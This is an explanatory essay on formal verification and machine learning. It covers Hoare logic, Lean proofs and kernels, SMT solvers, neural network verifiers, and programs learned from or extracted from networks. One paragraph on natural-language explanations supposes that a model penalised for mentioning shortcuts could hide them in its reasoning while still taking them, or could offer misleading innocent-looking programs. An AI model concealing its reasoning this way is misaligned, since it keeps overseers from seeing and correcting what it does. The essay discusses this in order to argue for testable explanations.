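# Formal verification as a target for explainable machine learning, and the combination of theorem proving with learning

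## What do a program's meaning, a specification and a machine-checked proof consist of?

The workings of machine-learned systems are opaque even to the people who train them, while ordinary programs and mathematical proofs have an exact meaning that a computer can check. Can people build learned systems as programs and proofs, or at least explain them that way?

Formal verification uses logic to establish what software or hardware will do. Engineers have applied it to processors, compilers, operating systems and cryptographic libraries, and mathematicians use much the same tools to check theorems. The developers of Lean, a widely used system for writing and checking proofs, see little difference between the two jobs, because once someone has described a program in mathematical terms, a claim about the program is a theorem. Neural networks have mostly not been verified this way. Ladner, Kaulen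 and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that deep-learning systems "largely lack formal guarantees on their behavior."

### Syntax and semantics

The syntax of a language is the set of rules that determine which strings of symbols are well formed. Its semantics is the exact meaning of those strings, defined by rules for what each expression computes or asserts. For example, the rule for conditionals is that "if C then A else B" has the value of A when C is true and the value of B when C is false. With a rule like this for every construct, the meaning of a long program follows from the meanings of its parts. Two people who disagree about what the program does on some input can settle it by applying the rules.

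A program's meaning depends on the rules someone chooses for its operations. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), C. A. R. Hoare considered addition on a computer whose largest integer is 3. There, 2 + 3 could have no result, equal 3 because the machine stops at its maximum, or equal 1 because the machine wraps around to 0 after 3. The same program text has a different meaning under each convention, and a proof that relies on one of them holds only on machines that follow it.

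A trained neural network also has an exact semantics. It multiplies the inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function such as replacing negative values with zero, and repeats these steps. Anyone with a computer can work out the output for a given input. But these rules only give the meaning of individual arithmetic steps, and a person can't find out why a network brakes for a pedestrian by reading a billion such steps. The network is opaque because it lacks readable parts, whereas programs that people write usually come in parts that have a purpose and often a name.

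### Specifications

A specification is a statement in a formal logic of what a system must do. It commonly consists of a precondition, which must be true before the program runs, and a postcondition, which must be true of the result. Hoare wrote P {Q} R for the claim that if P holds before program Q starts, then R holds when Q finishes. He credited the approach largely to Robert Floyd. Leroy's *How can we reason about software?* (2021) traces it through Floyd's 1967 paper "Assigning Meanings to Programs" back to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing.

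Hoare's example was a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. While y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The postcondition is that r is smaller than y and that x = r + y × q.

The proof depends on the equation x = r + y × q being true at every stage. It is true at the start, because x = x + y × 0. Each pass through the loop preserves it, because taking y away from r and adding 1 to q changes the right-hand side by −y + y. The loop stops only when y is larger than r, which is the other half of the postcondition. Hoare's fully formal version takes twelve lines, each justified by an axiom, a lemma or a rule of inference applied to earlier lines.

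If y is 0, the program keeps subtracting 0 from r and never stops. The theorem is still true, because P {Q} R means only that R holds *if* the program finishes, as Hoare stated explicitly. Someone who also wants the program to finish has to specify and prove that separately.

### A speed controller, proved and tested

Suppose a small program limits a vehicle's speed. Its inputs are the distance d to the nearest obstacle and the requested speed v. When d is under 20, the program returns the smaller of 5 and v. Otherwise it returns v. The specification is that whenever d is under 20, the output is at most 5.

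The proof goes by cases. For any v and any d under 20, the rule for conditionals implies that the program returns the smaller of 5 and v. If v is 5 or less, the output is v. If v is more than 5, the output is 5. Either way the output is at most 5, so the specification holds for every d under 20. When d is 20 or more, the specification places no requirement on the output. This short proof covers infinitely many inputs because it relies on no facts about d and v beyond the assumptions.

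If the programmer types 19 instead of 20, and all distances and speeds are whole numbers, the program breaks its specification only when d is 19 and v is above 5. If a tester then draws a thousand inputs at random, with d between 0 and 999 and v between 0 and 30, each input has a probability of 1/1000 × 25/31, or about 0.0008, of triggering the fault. All thousand tests will therefore pass about 45% of the time.

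A good tester would find the mistake by trying values around 20, but this depends on guessing where the mistake is likely to be. Hoare wrote that programmers of his day usually tried a reasonable variety of cases and, when these all seemed to work, believed that the program always would. Attempting a proof reveals the mistake without such a guess. When d is 19, the faulty program returns v unchanged, so whoever is writing the proof must show that v is at most 5 while knowing nothing about v. They can't do this, so the proof fails at the step that corresponds to the fault.

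But the specification is weak. A program that always returned 0 would satisfy it, as would one that always returned −100, which might mean full speed in reverse. Hoare noted that the property he proved of his division program was also necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Engineers also can't determine by logic alone whether 5 is slow enough on a wet road.

### Proof assistants, tactics and the kernel

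A proof on paper still needs a careful reader to check it. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is software in which people write statements and proofs, and it checks every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. New formal proofs usually build on earlier results. By Hales's count, Lean's shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, and a new proof can cite any of them.

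Here is the speed controller in Lean, with whole-number inputs:

```
def limit (d v : Int) : Int :=
  if d < 20 then min 5 v else v

theorem limit_safe (d v : Int) (h : d < 20) :
    limit d v ≤ 5 := by
  unfold limit
  split
  · omega
  · omega
```

The first two lines are the program. The next two are the specification, which is that the output is at most 5 for all integers d and v, given an assumption h that d is under 20. Everything after "by" is the proof, which consists of tactics.

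A tactic is a command that turns a proof goal into simpler goals, and a proof script is a sequence of tactics. The proof is complete when no goals remain. In a simple example from the Rocq manual, a tactic replaces the goal "A and B" with two goals, A and B. In the controller proof, "unfold" replaces the name of the program with its definition, and "split" creates one goal for each branch of the conditional. In the first branch, the goal is to show that the smaller of 5 and v is at most 5. In the second, the assumptions include both that d is under 20 and that it isn't, and anything follows from a contradiction. The tactic "omega", which handles linear arithmetic on whole numbers, proves both goals. Lean's home page shows a more powerful tactic, "grind", which does case analysis and solves systems of linear inequalities in a single command.

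Tactics can be elaborate programs, and elaborate programs have bugs, so Lean checks the proofs they produce. Each tactic builds part of what the Lean reference manual calls a proof term, a full record of the argument in Lean's core logic. In that logic a proposition is a type and a proof of it is an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that an object has the right type. The kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that checks the final proof, does this. According to the manual, a bug in a tactic can at worst produce a confusing error message. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said in an interview with Ben Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that Lean is a big piece of code, but a user who wants to trust a result needs to trust only the kernel.

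This design lets people accept proofs from sources they have no reason to trust. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to the inside of Lean, quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala on this principle, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn: a reader can ignore possible bugs in the search that found a proof and rely on the small program that checks the result. The proof may come from a student, a blind enumeration of possibilities or an unreliable AI model. The kernel receives only the finished steps and rejects any that do not follow by a rule. If the kernel is sound, a mistake in the search can waste time but cannot make a false theorem pass.

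That proviso matters in practice, since *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike in 2026 of newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner and his colleagues recommend running important proofs through several independent checkers. Lean's guide to validating proofs classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", the category for which it recommends the strictest tests available.

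The biggest test of this arrangement so far came in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland's log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows that Lean's kernel replayed all 175,187 modules without rejecting any, and that nanoda, a checker with separate code, accepted the whole export in under 28 minutes.

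The communities also confirmed that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, in a form that experts had already vetted. The kernel cannot confirm this because Lean accepts a misstated claim as readily as a correctly stated one, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. Only a human reader can notice that a claim is not the intended one.

### Proof assistants, solvers and network verifiers

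A proof assistant takes a set of definitions, a statement and a proof, and either accepts the proof or reports an error at a particular step. An error means that the proof doesn't work, but it usually doesn't show whether the statement is true or false. The logic can express almost any conventional mathematics, but a person or a program has to come up with the proof.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver automatically searches for values of the unknowns that make a formula true. The formula may involve arithmetic and other common theories. To verify the speed controller, the user asks the solver for a violation of the specification, which means values of d and v such that d is under 20 and the output is above 5. For the correct controller, the solver reports that no such values exist, which proves the specification. For the version with the typing mistake, it would return something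 like d = 19 and v = 6. The solver may also stop without an answer or run out of time, in which case the user doesn't learn whether the program meets the specification.

A solver is convenient, but it is a large program with no small kernel to check its results, so users must trust all of it unless it also prints a proof for another tool to check. According to the Lean tutorial, automated systems often favor power and speed over guaranteed soundness. Since 2013, Lean's developers have aimed to combine a small trusted kernel with the kind of automation that SMT solvers offer.

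A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network's outputs satisfy a property for every input in a given region. In the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, each problem consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the precondition might allow every pixel of one image to vary by a small amount, and the postcondition might be that the network still reads the same digit. As with an SMT solver, the specification file describes a counterexample, and the property holds if none exists. The verifier reports that the property holds, produces an input that violates it, or reaches no verdict. Many verifiers compute limits on what the network can output over the region, and those limits may be too loose to decide the question, so a verifier may return "unknown" even when the network satisfies the property.

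The competition's organizers treat a wrong answer as much worse than no answer. A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organizers also face a rounding problem that has no clean solution. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the network rounds every result when it runs, so an input very close to the boundary of a property can satisfy the property in the proof but violate it when the network runs, or the reverse.

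### Where learning and verification meet

Now suppose a company has trained a neural network to do the speed controller's job, using records of careful driving. There are three ways to use verification here.

The company can turn the learned system into a program, either by training it in that form from the beginning or by recovering a program from the finished network. If the result were the two-line conditional above, an engineer could read it, see the 20 and the 5, and prove the specification in a minute. This is hard because the program has to be short enough to read and also match what the network learned, and such a program may not exist.

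Or the company can leave the network alone and prove properties of it. It would give a verifier the network, the region in which d runs from 0 to just under 20 and v from 0 to 30, and the requirement that the output be at most 5. A proof would guarantee that limit over the whole region, but it wouldn't explain how the network arrives at its speeds. A researcher with an explanation of how the network works could try to prove something more ambitious than a speed limit, by writing the explanation as a formal claim and trying to prove that the network matches it.

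The remaining possibility is to have a learned system find the proofs. A language model could write the tactics for the controller above, just as an AI wrote the 17 million lines for the Riemann hypothesis. The model would remain opaque, but this would not weaken the guarantee that the theorem is true, because the kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it.

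## Why might a program or a logical formula be a better explanation than a sentence or a picture?

Suppose a company has to explain its trained speed controller to a safety inspector. It could offer a sentence ("the car slows down near obstacles"), a picture (a chart of how strongly the network responds to each input), or the program "if d < 20 then min 5 v else v". The sentence doesn't specify how near or how slow. The chart covers only the cases used to make it, so the inspector has to guess about the rest. The inspector can use the program to calculate the speed at any distance and prove that it never exceeds 5 when an obstacle is closer than 20. The calculation and the proof are of little use if the network behaves differently from the program.

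### What the proponents propose

The most direct proposal is to do without the network. In *Position Paper*, Juliano (2019) called for "transparent machine learning", in which a learning system would produce source code in a widely known programming language. Juliano's top priority, above efficiency and every other goal, was that a reasonably skilled engineer should be able to understand and modify the code. The long-term aim was to use languages that can express detailed specifications, so that each program would be correct by construction. The paper proposes research directions and does not present a working system.

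The computer scientist Swarat Chaudhuri and his collaborators make a weaker claim, and they have working systems as examples. *Neurosymbolic Programming* (Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) describes neurosymbolic programs as "commonly" easier to interpret and verify than neural networks. It defines a neurosymbolic program as one that uses neural components along with either symbolic components or symbolic composition. A symbolic component comes with readable code or at least a partial specification, while a neural component is a black box with no specification given in advance. Composition is symbolic when the parts must meet certain requirements where they connect, as when one function accepts only the type of data that another returns.

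Other researchers, working under the name "verified AI", are willing to keep the network. They want strong, ideally provable, assurance that the whole system meets a mathematical specification, whether or not anyone can understand its parts.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go furthest, arguing in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. They want powerful deployed systems to be proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. They expect this software will generally not be neural networks, because their insides look too messy to verify.

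Networks would still do the learning. A training algorithm can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error and so improve a network step by step, whereas a search through all possible Python programs has no such guidance. But Tegmark and Omohundro argue that once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary software could run it just as efficiently. An AI would either write that software directly or extract it from the trained network.

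This assumes that someone can rewrite what the network learned as ordinary software of a manageable size. Tegmark and Omohundro point to rapid progress in mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of a trained network's weights and activations into steps a person can follow. But they concede that an AI might need to reach AGI level before it could turn all its black-box knowledge into code, and by then it may be too late.

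The case for programs as explanations combines four claims: a program has one definite meaning, people can check it against a specification, people can read it, and it correctly describes what the network learned. Formal semantics by itself establishes only the first.

### What a definite meaning is good for

In an example from Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025), a method called NEAR learned a program that labels the behavior of two laboratory mice as a "sniff" or not. Its accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a neural network. The program tests whether 0.0217d − 0.2785 is true, where d is the distance between the mice. If so, it returns a weighted sum of acceleration measurements plus 3.7426. If not, it returns −0.2143d + 1.822. In Chaudhuri's English paraphrase, the mice are sniffing if they are close together; otherwise, they are sniffing if their accelerations differ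 only a little.

The English sentence is less precise than the program. If a positive number counts as "true" and as "sniff", the mice's accelerations matter only when the distance d is above about 12.8. Below that, the program reports a sniff only when d is under about 8.5, so it never reports one between about 8.5 and 12.8. A reader with a calculator can work this out from the program but not from the English sentence, and a biologist who finds it absurd can see exactly what to dispute.

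That reading depends on the convention about positive numbers. As with Hoare's addition, a program has a definite meaning only once its language defines such conventions, and some languages leave some of them undefined. *Toward Programming Languages for Reasoning* (Marron, 2024) lists seven common features that make code hard to reason about, including behaviors that many languages leave partly open, such as whether sorting keeps tied items in their original order. Marron's remedy is Bosque, a language designed by removing troublesome features.

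A definite meaning gives programs an advantage over sentences and pictures, but none over networks, whose arithmetic is just as exact.

### Checking needs a specification

The speed controller's specification is so simple that a proof can still work when part of the program is a black box. Suppose the company uses "if d < 20 then min 5 v else net d v", where "net" is a neural network. The output is still at most 5 whenever d is under 20, whatever the network returns. Chaudhuri describes researchers who verify control programs this way. They replace the neural part with an arbitrary choice and prove that the program is safe for every choice. The proof covers only what the readable part guarantees, so here it places no limit on the speed at a distance of 21.

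Many tasks that people give to networks have no such specification. For example, nobody has written a short formula that is true of all pictures of cats and of nothing else. Engineers can instead specify the larger system. They can require an emergency braking system to keep a minimum distance from anything on the road, and then work out what the part that recognizes objects must do to meet that requirement. They can also prove a relative property, such as that small changes to the pixels never change the label. Both guarantees are useful, but the relative property doesn't show that the labels are correct, since a network that labels every picture "dog" also has it.

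Machine learning usually uses examples in place of a specification, but many different programs may fit the same examples. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) calls it a fundamental challenge to ensure that the learned program is the intended one, even when the program is fairly interpretable. There can be too many candidates for a user to check by hand.

Even with a perfect specification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its input-output behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953. The speed limit shows why. For any program Q, we can build a new program that first runs Q and then returns a speed of 100. The new program breaks the limit exactly when Q finishes. So an algorithm that could decide whether each program obeys the limit could also decide whether any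 given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Similarly, Marron mentions that there is no general method for finding loop invariants, which are facts like Hoare's x = r + y × q that stay true on every pass through a loop.

The theorem rules out a method that can verify every program, but engineers only need to verify the ones they use, and most real code is much simpler than the worst case. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that good programmers always have some argument for why their code is correct, which a prover can use as a starting point. Engineers can also choose a language in which every program finishes, although Juliano warns that a program may still take an impractically long time to do so.

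Rice's theorem is also no reason to prefer networks. It does not apply to a network that performs a fixed number of steps on a finite set of possible inputs, since someone could in principle try every input. But that would take far too long, and Chaudhuri and colleagues note that analyzing even simple properties of deep networks is NP-hard, which means that every known method can take impractically long in the worst case.

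Tegmark and Omohundro argue for proof on the grounds that computers are finite, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful adversary may find it. This is correct for a finite formal model. But the shortest proof might consist of checking an astronomical number of states, and the argument covers safety only as the specification defines it.

### Short programs are readable, and long ones may not be

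Juliano expected the first systems of this kind to write incomprehensible code, and gave an example in which a function called "_EB29F654701535CC" takes inputs named "_0" to "_3". He called making such code legible the "labeling problem". Better names would help, but the code would also need algorithms and data structures that programmers recognize, and comments that explain the purpose of each part. Juliano thought a full solution might require general AI.

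One objection is that a huge program is no clearer than a network. Juliano agrees that "incomprehensible source code is just another type of opaque model". Anyone can mechanically translate a network into Python, with one line for each multiplication. The resulting program describes the network perfectly but is no easier to read.

The usual reply is that people manage large programs by dividing them into parts. Someone who knows what a sorting function guarantees can use it without reading its code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to verify large programs one function at a time. This works if the program has parts whose jobs can be described. Whether trained networks contain such parts is an empirical question, and mechanically translating a network into Python would not reveal them.

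Adding neural components to a readable program makes it partly opaque. *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* (2024) makes this criticism of neurosymbolic programs and describes two remedies. Some researchers allow only interpretable operations, and others build the neural parts around prototypes, which makes those parts somewhat easier to interpret. The mouse program needed no neural parts, but its inputs already included distances and accelerations, whereas a program that started from video pixels would first have had to find the mice.

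Readable code may also be slow. Juliano proposes keeping two versions, one for people and one for the machine, and having the system produce a proof that the two are equivalent. A small trusted checker can then verify the proof.

### When does a program describe a network?

Someone could study the outputs of the trained speed controller, write the two-line program, and find that the program and the network agree on every test. The network might still work in a completely different way and give a different output on some untested input. The program's semantics do not rule this out. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network computes.

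In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) propose a test based on abstract interpretation, which analyzes programs by tracking simplified descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. For example, an analyst who knows only that one number is positive and another is negative can conclude that their product is negative. An abstraction map converts actual values to descriptions, such as −7 to "negative", and a concretization map goes from descriptions back to values.

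To apply this, the analyst divides a network t into stages and writes a program h with the same number of steps. After stage i, the abstraction map αᵢ translates the network's internal numbers into the program's symbols, and the concretization map γᵢ translates symbols back into numbers. In the table, t≤i is the network through stage i, t>i is the rest of the network, and hᵢ is step i of the program. At every stage, each equation must hold with probability at least 1 − ε over inputs x drawn from a chosen distribution.

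| Axiom | Equation | What the analyst compares |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(t≤i(x)) = h≤i(α₀(x)) | Internal states, after running both from the start |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(t≤i(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(t≤i−1(x))) | Internal states, after a single step |
| Prefix replaceability | t(x) = t>i(γᵢ(h≤i(α₀(x)))) | Final outputs, with all stages up to i replaced |
| Component replaceability | t(x) = t>i(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(t≤i−1(x))))) | Final outputs, with one stage replaced |

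Testing each step separately is not enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the program could be wrong on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which they had trained to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be made true. It was right 99.76% of the time. In their explanation, the first part of the network converts the formula into a list of clauses. Then 34 neurons test different combinations of true and false values, and the last part outputs yes if any of these neurons is active.

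The explanation of the network's first part matched its internal state on every test formula, as long as the order within a clause didn't matter. For the 34 neurons, the researchers compared two descriptions. A simple one, in which each neuron responds to any of a set of combinations, failed to predict the neurons' states for about 31% of formulas. A more complicated one, using decision trees, failed for about 18%. But when the researchers substituted each description into the network, the simple one changed 0.3% of final answers and the decision trees changed 1.3%. Comparing only the final answers would therefore have favored the simple description, even though it was worse at predicting the neurons' states.

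Whether an explanation passes also depends on how the analyst translates the network's numbers into symbols. Palumbo and colleagues tested an earlier explanation of a network that uses trigonometry to add numbers modulo 113. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated internal states as equal if they had the same effect on later stages. When they instead rounded the numbers to one decimal place, the match at one stage failed every time. These error rates are estimated from sampled inputs, not proved, and the axioms do not measure whether a person can understand the program.

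Two different explanations might both pass such a test. A circuit is the part of a network said to produce a given behavior. Researchers have found that one circuit can fit several algorithms, and that one algorithm can fit several circuits. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) therefore compare whole families of networks. They call two interpretations equivalent if any network that fits one also fits the other.

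Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from a sample. They create variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the behavior, then measure how well a linear formula can convert one network's internal activity into another's. The score is near 1 if a network's own variants are no more similar to it than the other network is, and near 0 if its variants are always more similar.

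They tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and made 100 networks from each. Four solutions sorted the list and two counted duplicates. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. On a task of completing sentences with the right name, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 with one another, Pythia models scored 0.92 with one another, and the score between the two families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

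If this holds up, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. The method cannot produce the explanation, though, and the definition again depends on which translations the analyst allows. Without restrictions, almost any circuit can count as an implementation of almost any interpretation.

### Natural language as the alternative

Language models already produce explanations in ordinary language, including the reasoning that many of them write before an answer. These explanations are easy to read and can cover subjects for which nobody could write a program, but they may leave out what matters. For example, if developers penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, it could learn to leave them out while still taking them. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would then wrongly conclude that it had stopped taking shortcuts.

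A model could also learn to write misleading programs if developers rewarded it for explaining itself with innocent-looking ones. But people can run such a program alongside the model and count the disagreements, whereas a sentence like "I considered both options carefully" contains no prediction they could test this way. If the program is itself the deployed system, as Juliano proposed, there is no separate explanation that could be wrong.

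Sentences and pictures are still useful for coming up with explanations to test. Palumbo and colleagues used a chart of attention in the first part of their network, which shows which positions in the formula each position draws information from. The chart gave them the idea that this part reads clauses. They could not tell from the chart for the second part how the network reaches its answer, so they had to examine individual neurons and fit decision trees to them.

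## Can a system be trained to be a readable program, or to obey a formula, from the start?

Researchers have trained readable programs to drive simulated cars, play simple video games and process short strings of symbols. In a few cases, a solver has proved a useful property of the resulting program. The programs often perform worse than networks, and on harder tasks they grow too long to read. Another approach is to train a network to satisfy a formula and then use a verifier to check that it does.

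### A neural network as the teacher of a program

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward. It learns a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network because a program is hard to improve in small steps. For example, changing one comparison in a program that drives a car can make the car hit a wall instead of finishing its lap.

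Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by training a network first and using it as a teacher. The task was to drive around a track in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, using 29 sensors to set the steering and acceleration. Their method has six steps:

1. Train a network to drive by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Write a "sketch", a grammar that limits which programs the search may consider.
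3. Let the network drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and the network's actions.
4. List program templates that the sketch allows, shorter ones first, and tune the numbers in each so that its actions are as close as possible to the network's. Try the closest programs on the track and keep the one with the highest reward.
5. Let this program drive a lap, run the network on the sensor readings from that lap to see what it would have done, and add the answers to the records.
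6. Search among similar programs for one that matches the larger set of records, and repeat from step 5 until the reward stops improving.

Step 5 is needed because a program that drifts toward a wall reaches situations the network avoided, so the original records don't show what to do there. When the researchers left this step out, the search reached its twelve-hour limit without finding a program that could finish a lap. It also failed without the sketch. Without the teacher, it found a program that took over two minutes per lap on the easier of two tracks, and none for the harder track.

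The sketch contained a lot of human knowledge. It allowed only programs that switch between PID controllers, which engineers have long used to hold a quantity near a target. A PID controller adds up three weighted terms: the current error, the sum of recent errors, and how fast the quantity is changing. One learned program for acceleration aims for an engine speed of 0.44 if the car's position is within 0.001 of the center line, on a scale from −1 to 1, and otherwise aims for 0.40. It sets the acceleration to 3.97 times the current error, plus 0.01 times the sum of the last five errors, plus 48.79 times the latest drop in engine speed. The program uses only two of the 29 sensors, and an engineer could follow it in a few minutes.

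It was also slower than its teacher. Its laps took 61.6 seconds on the easier track, compared with the teacher's 54.3 seconds, and 2 minutes 39 seconds on the harder one, compared with 1 minute 50 seconds.

Verma and colleagues proved two properties of the acceleration program. If the engine speed has changed by less than 0.006 in total over the last few readings, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. For sensor readings in the normal range, the acceleration stays between −54.53 and 53.03. They concede that this second property is not very useful, because the simulator cuts off extreme values anyway. Neither property implies that the car stays on the road. They could not prove even this much about the teacher, because its three layers of 600 units were too large for the network verifiers of 2018.

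The programs also completed laps on four unfamiliar tracks where the networks crashed. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded only because they drove more slowly. They halved the reward for speed and trained new networks. Only 13 of 30 learned to finish the easier training track, but 76% of those also finished one of the new tracks and 69% finished the other. On the harder training track, 4 of 15 networks learned to finish, and all four also finished both new tracks. The original result was therefore mostly evidence that driving slowly helps on unfamiliar tracks.

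### Decision trees that a solver can check

Interpretable policies have become a popular subject, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 88 works on them. An influential early one, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), introduced VIPER, a method designed mainly to make policies easy to verify. VIPER produces a decision tree, a nested series of if-then-else tests that each compare one input with a threshold. Each path through the tree ends in an action.

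VIPER also has a neural teacher that labels the situations the learner gets into. In addition, it uses the teacher's estimate of how much reward each action will lead to. In Pong, for example, the choice of move usually matters little until just before the ball arrives. For each recorded situation, VIPER calculates how much worse the worst action is than the teacher's choice, and it picks training examples in proportion to this difference. The tree therefore uses more of its tests on situations where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. To play Atari Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (tests and final actions), while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967.

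| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps, under simplified physics |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The player never loses, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far the inputs can change without changing the move, at five points |
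| Making a simulated "half-cheetah" run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

The most interesting proof is for toy Pong, where the ball bounces off three walls and the player guards the fourth side with a paddle. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If so, the same argument applies again from there, and the player never loses. This property is an invariant, like the equation that stays true throughout Hoare's division program. Both the tree and the game follow simple linear rules, so the researchers could write 40 steps of play as one formula and use Z3, an SMT solver, to search for a violation.

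Z3 found a case where the tree loses, although the tree had played perfectly in tests. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The researchers located the part of the tree that chose the bad action and added a test at the top that chooses a safer one. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Every check took under five seconds. The original network did not make this mistake, but the researchers could not tell whether it made others.

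This example shows what a program can offer over a network, and how much the proof depends on a model of the world. Bastani and colleagues had no formula for how Atari Pong behaves, so they could not prove that their tree wins, even though it scored perfectly.

The larger trees are easier for a solver to analyze than for a person. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can list the tests that led to a particular action but can't work through a deep tree in their head. The trees may be larger than necessary, as *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

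### Transformers that convert to Python

Decision trees suit tasks with a few numerical inputs. For sequences of symbols, *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) trains transformers with a restricted design, so that the finished network can be converted automatically into Python.

In an ordinary transformer, all the components read from and add to the same long lists of numbers, so it is hard to tell what any one number represents. In a Transformer Program, each component reads particular named variables and writes its result to a new variable. Attention, which moves information between positions in the text, follows explicit rules such as "at position 3, copy the symbol from position 2". The other layers become lookup tables. The resulting Python code is modeled on RASP.

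Gradual training can't work directly with all-or-nothing choices, such as which variable to read. So the network starts with a probability for each option, and lowering a setting called the temperature during training pushes it toward a single one. At the end, the researchers keep the most probable option for each choice and convert the network to code.

The programs got over 99% of output symbols right on five of seven small tasks, such as reversing or sorting up to eight symbols. They got 76% right when listing symbols by frequency. They scored 76.1 at finding names in news articles, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer. But their accuracy fell as inputs got longer and vocabularies larger, and in the hardest setting they were over 50 percentage points behind standard transformers.

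Friedman and colleagues themselves ask whether such programs are easier to understand. Their sorting program is about 300 lines long and relies on rules of thumb rather than a standard sorting algorithm. For example, one rule makes 1 a more likely answer for the first two places if the list contains a 1.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, tested the method more strictly, counting an answer as correct only if every symbol was correct. For addition, the best program got 75% of symbols right but under 3% of whole answers. Better training data and a larger model later raised the share of correct whole answers to 76%.

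They also used a solver to look for inputs on which the programs fail. One program, which counts how often each symbol occurs, scored perfectly on its test sample but answered 6 when given seven 4s. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly, but 7 was not on its list of possible answers because no training example had required it. The researchers added examples with larger counts and trained five new models. All five were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven symbols.

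So reading the code can reveal the cause of an error that a test score would not show. Reading the code works less well for the program that lists symbols by frequency, which has over 2,000 lines. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct output is 4, 3, 1, but the program outputs 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues found that the program counts the 4s correctly but then uses this count in a way that lowers the score for answering 3 by 8.6 points and the score for answering 4 by only 1.4. This explains one mistake, but they did not work out the program's overall algorithm.

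Converting a network to code can also make it less accurate. At one point in training, a network for addition got 90.5% of answers right while it could still blend several options, but the program extracted from it got only 14% right.

### Language models as the authors of policies

Many of these methods search for programs in a small language designed for the task. A language model can instead write candidate policies in ordinary Python, and a simulator can score them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes such systems for robots, grid worlds and games of cooperation.

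Rajabpour and colleagues tried this on mazes with few walls, where an agent senses only the cells around it. They used FunSearch, which repeatedly asks a language model, here one with 32 billion parameters, for better versions of promising programs. After 21 rounds, the model had written breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that explores every cell one step away, then every cell two steps away, and so on. The program solved both 20-by-20 and 100-by-100 mazes, while a neural network with memory received only 9% of the reward even on the small ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells. But a programmer would recognize the algorithm immediately, unlike the sorting rules that the Transformer Program learned.

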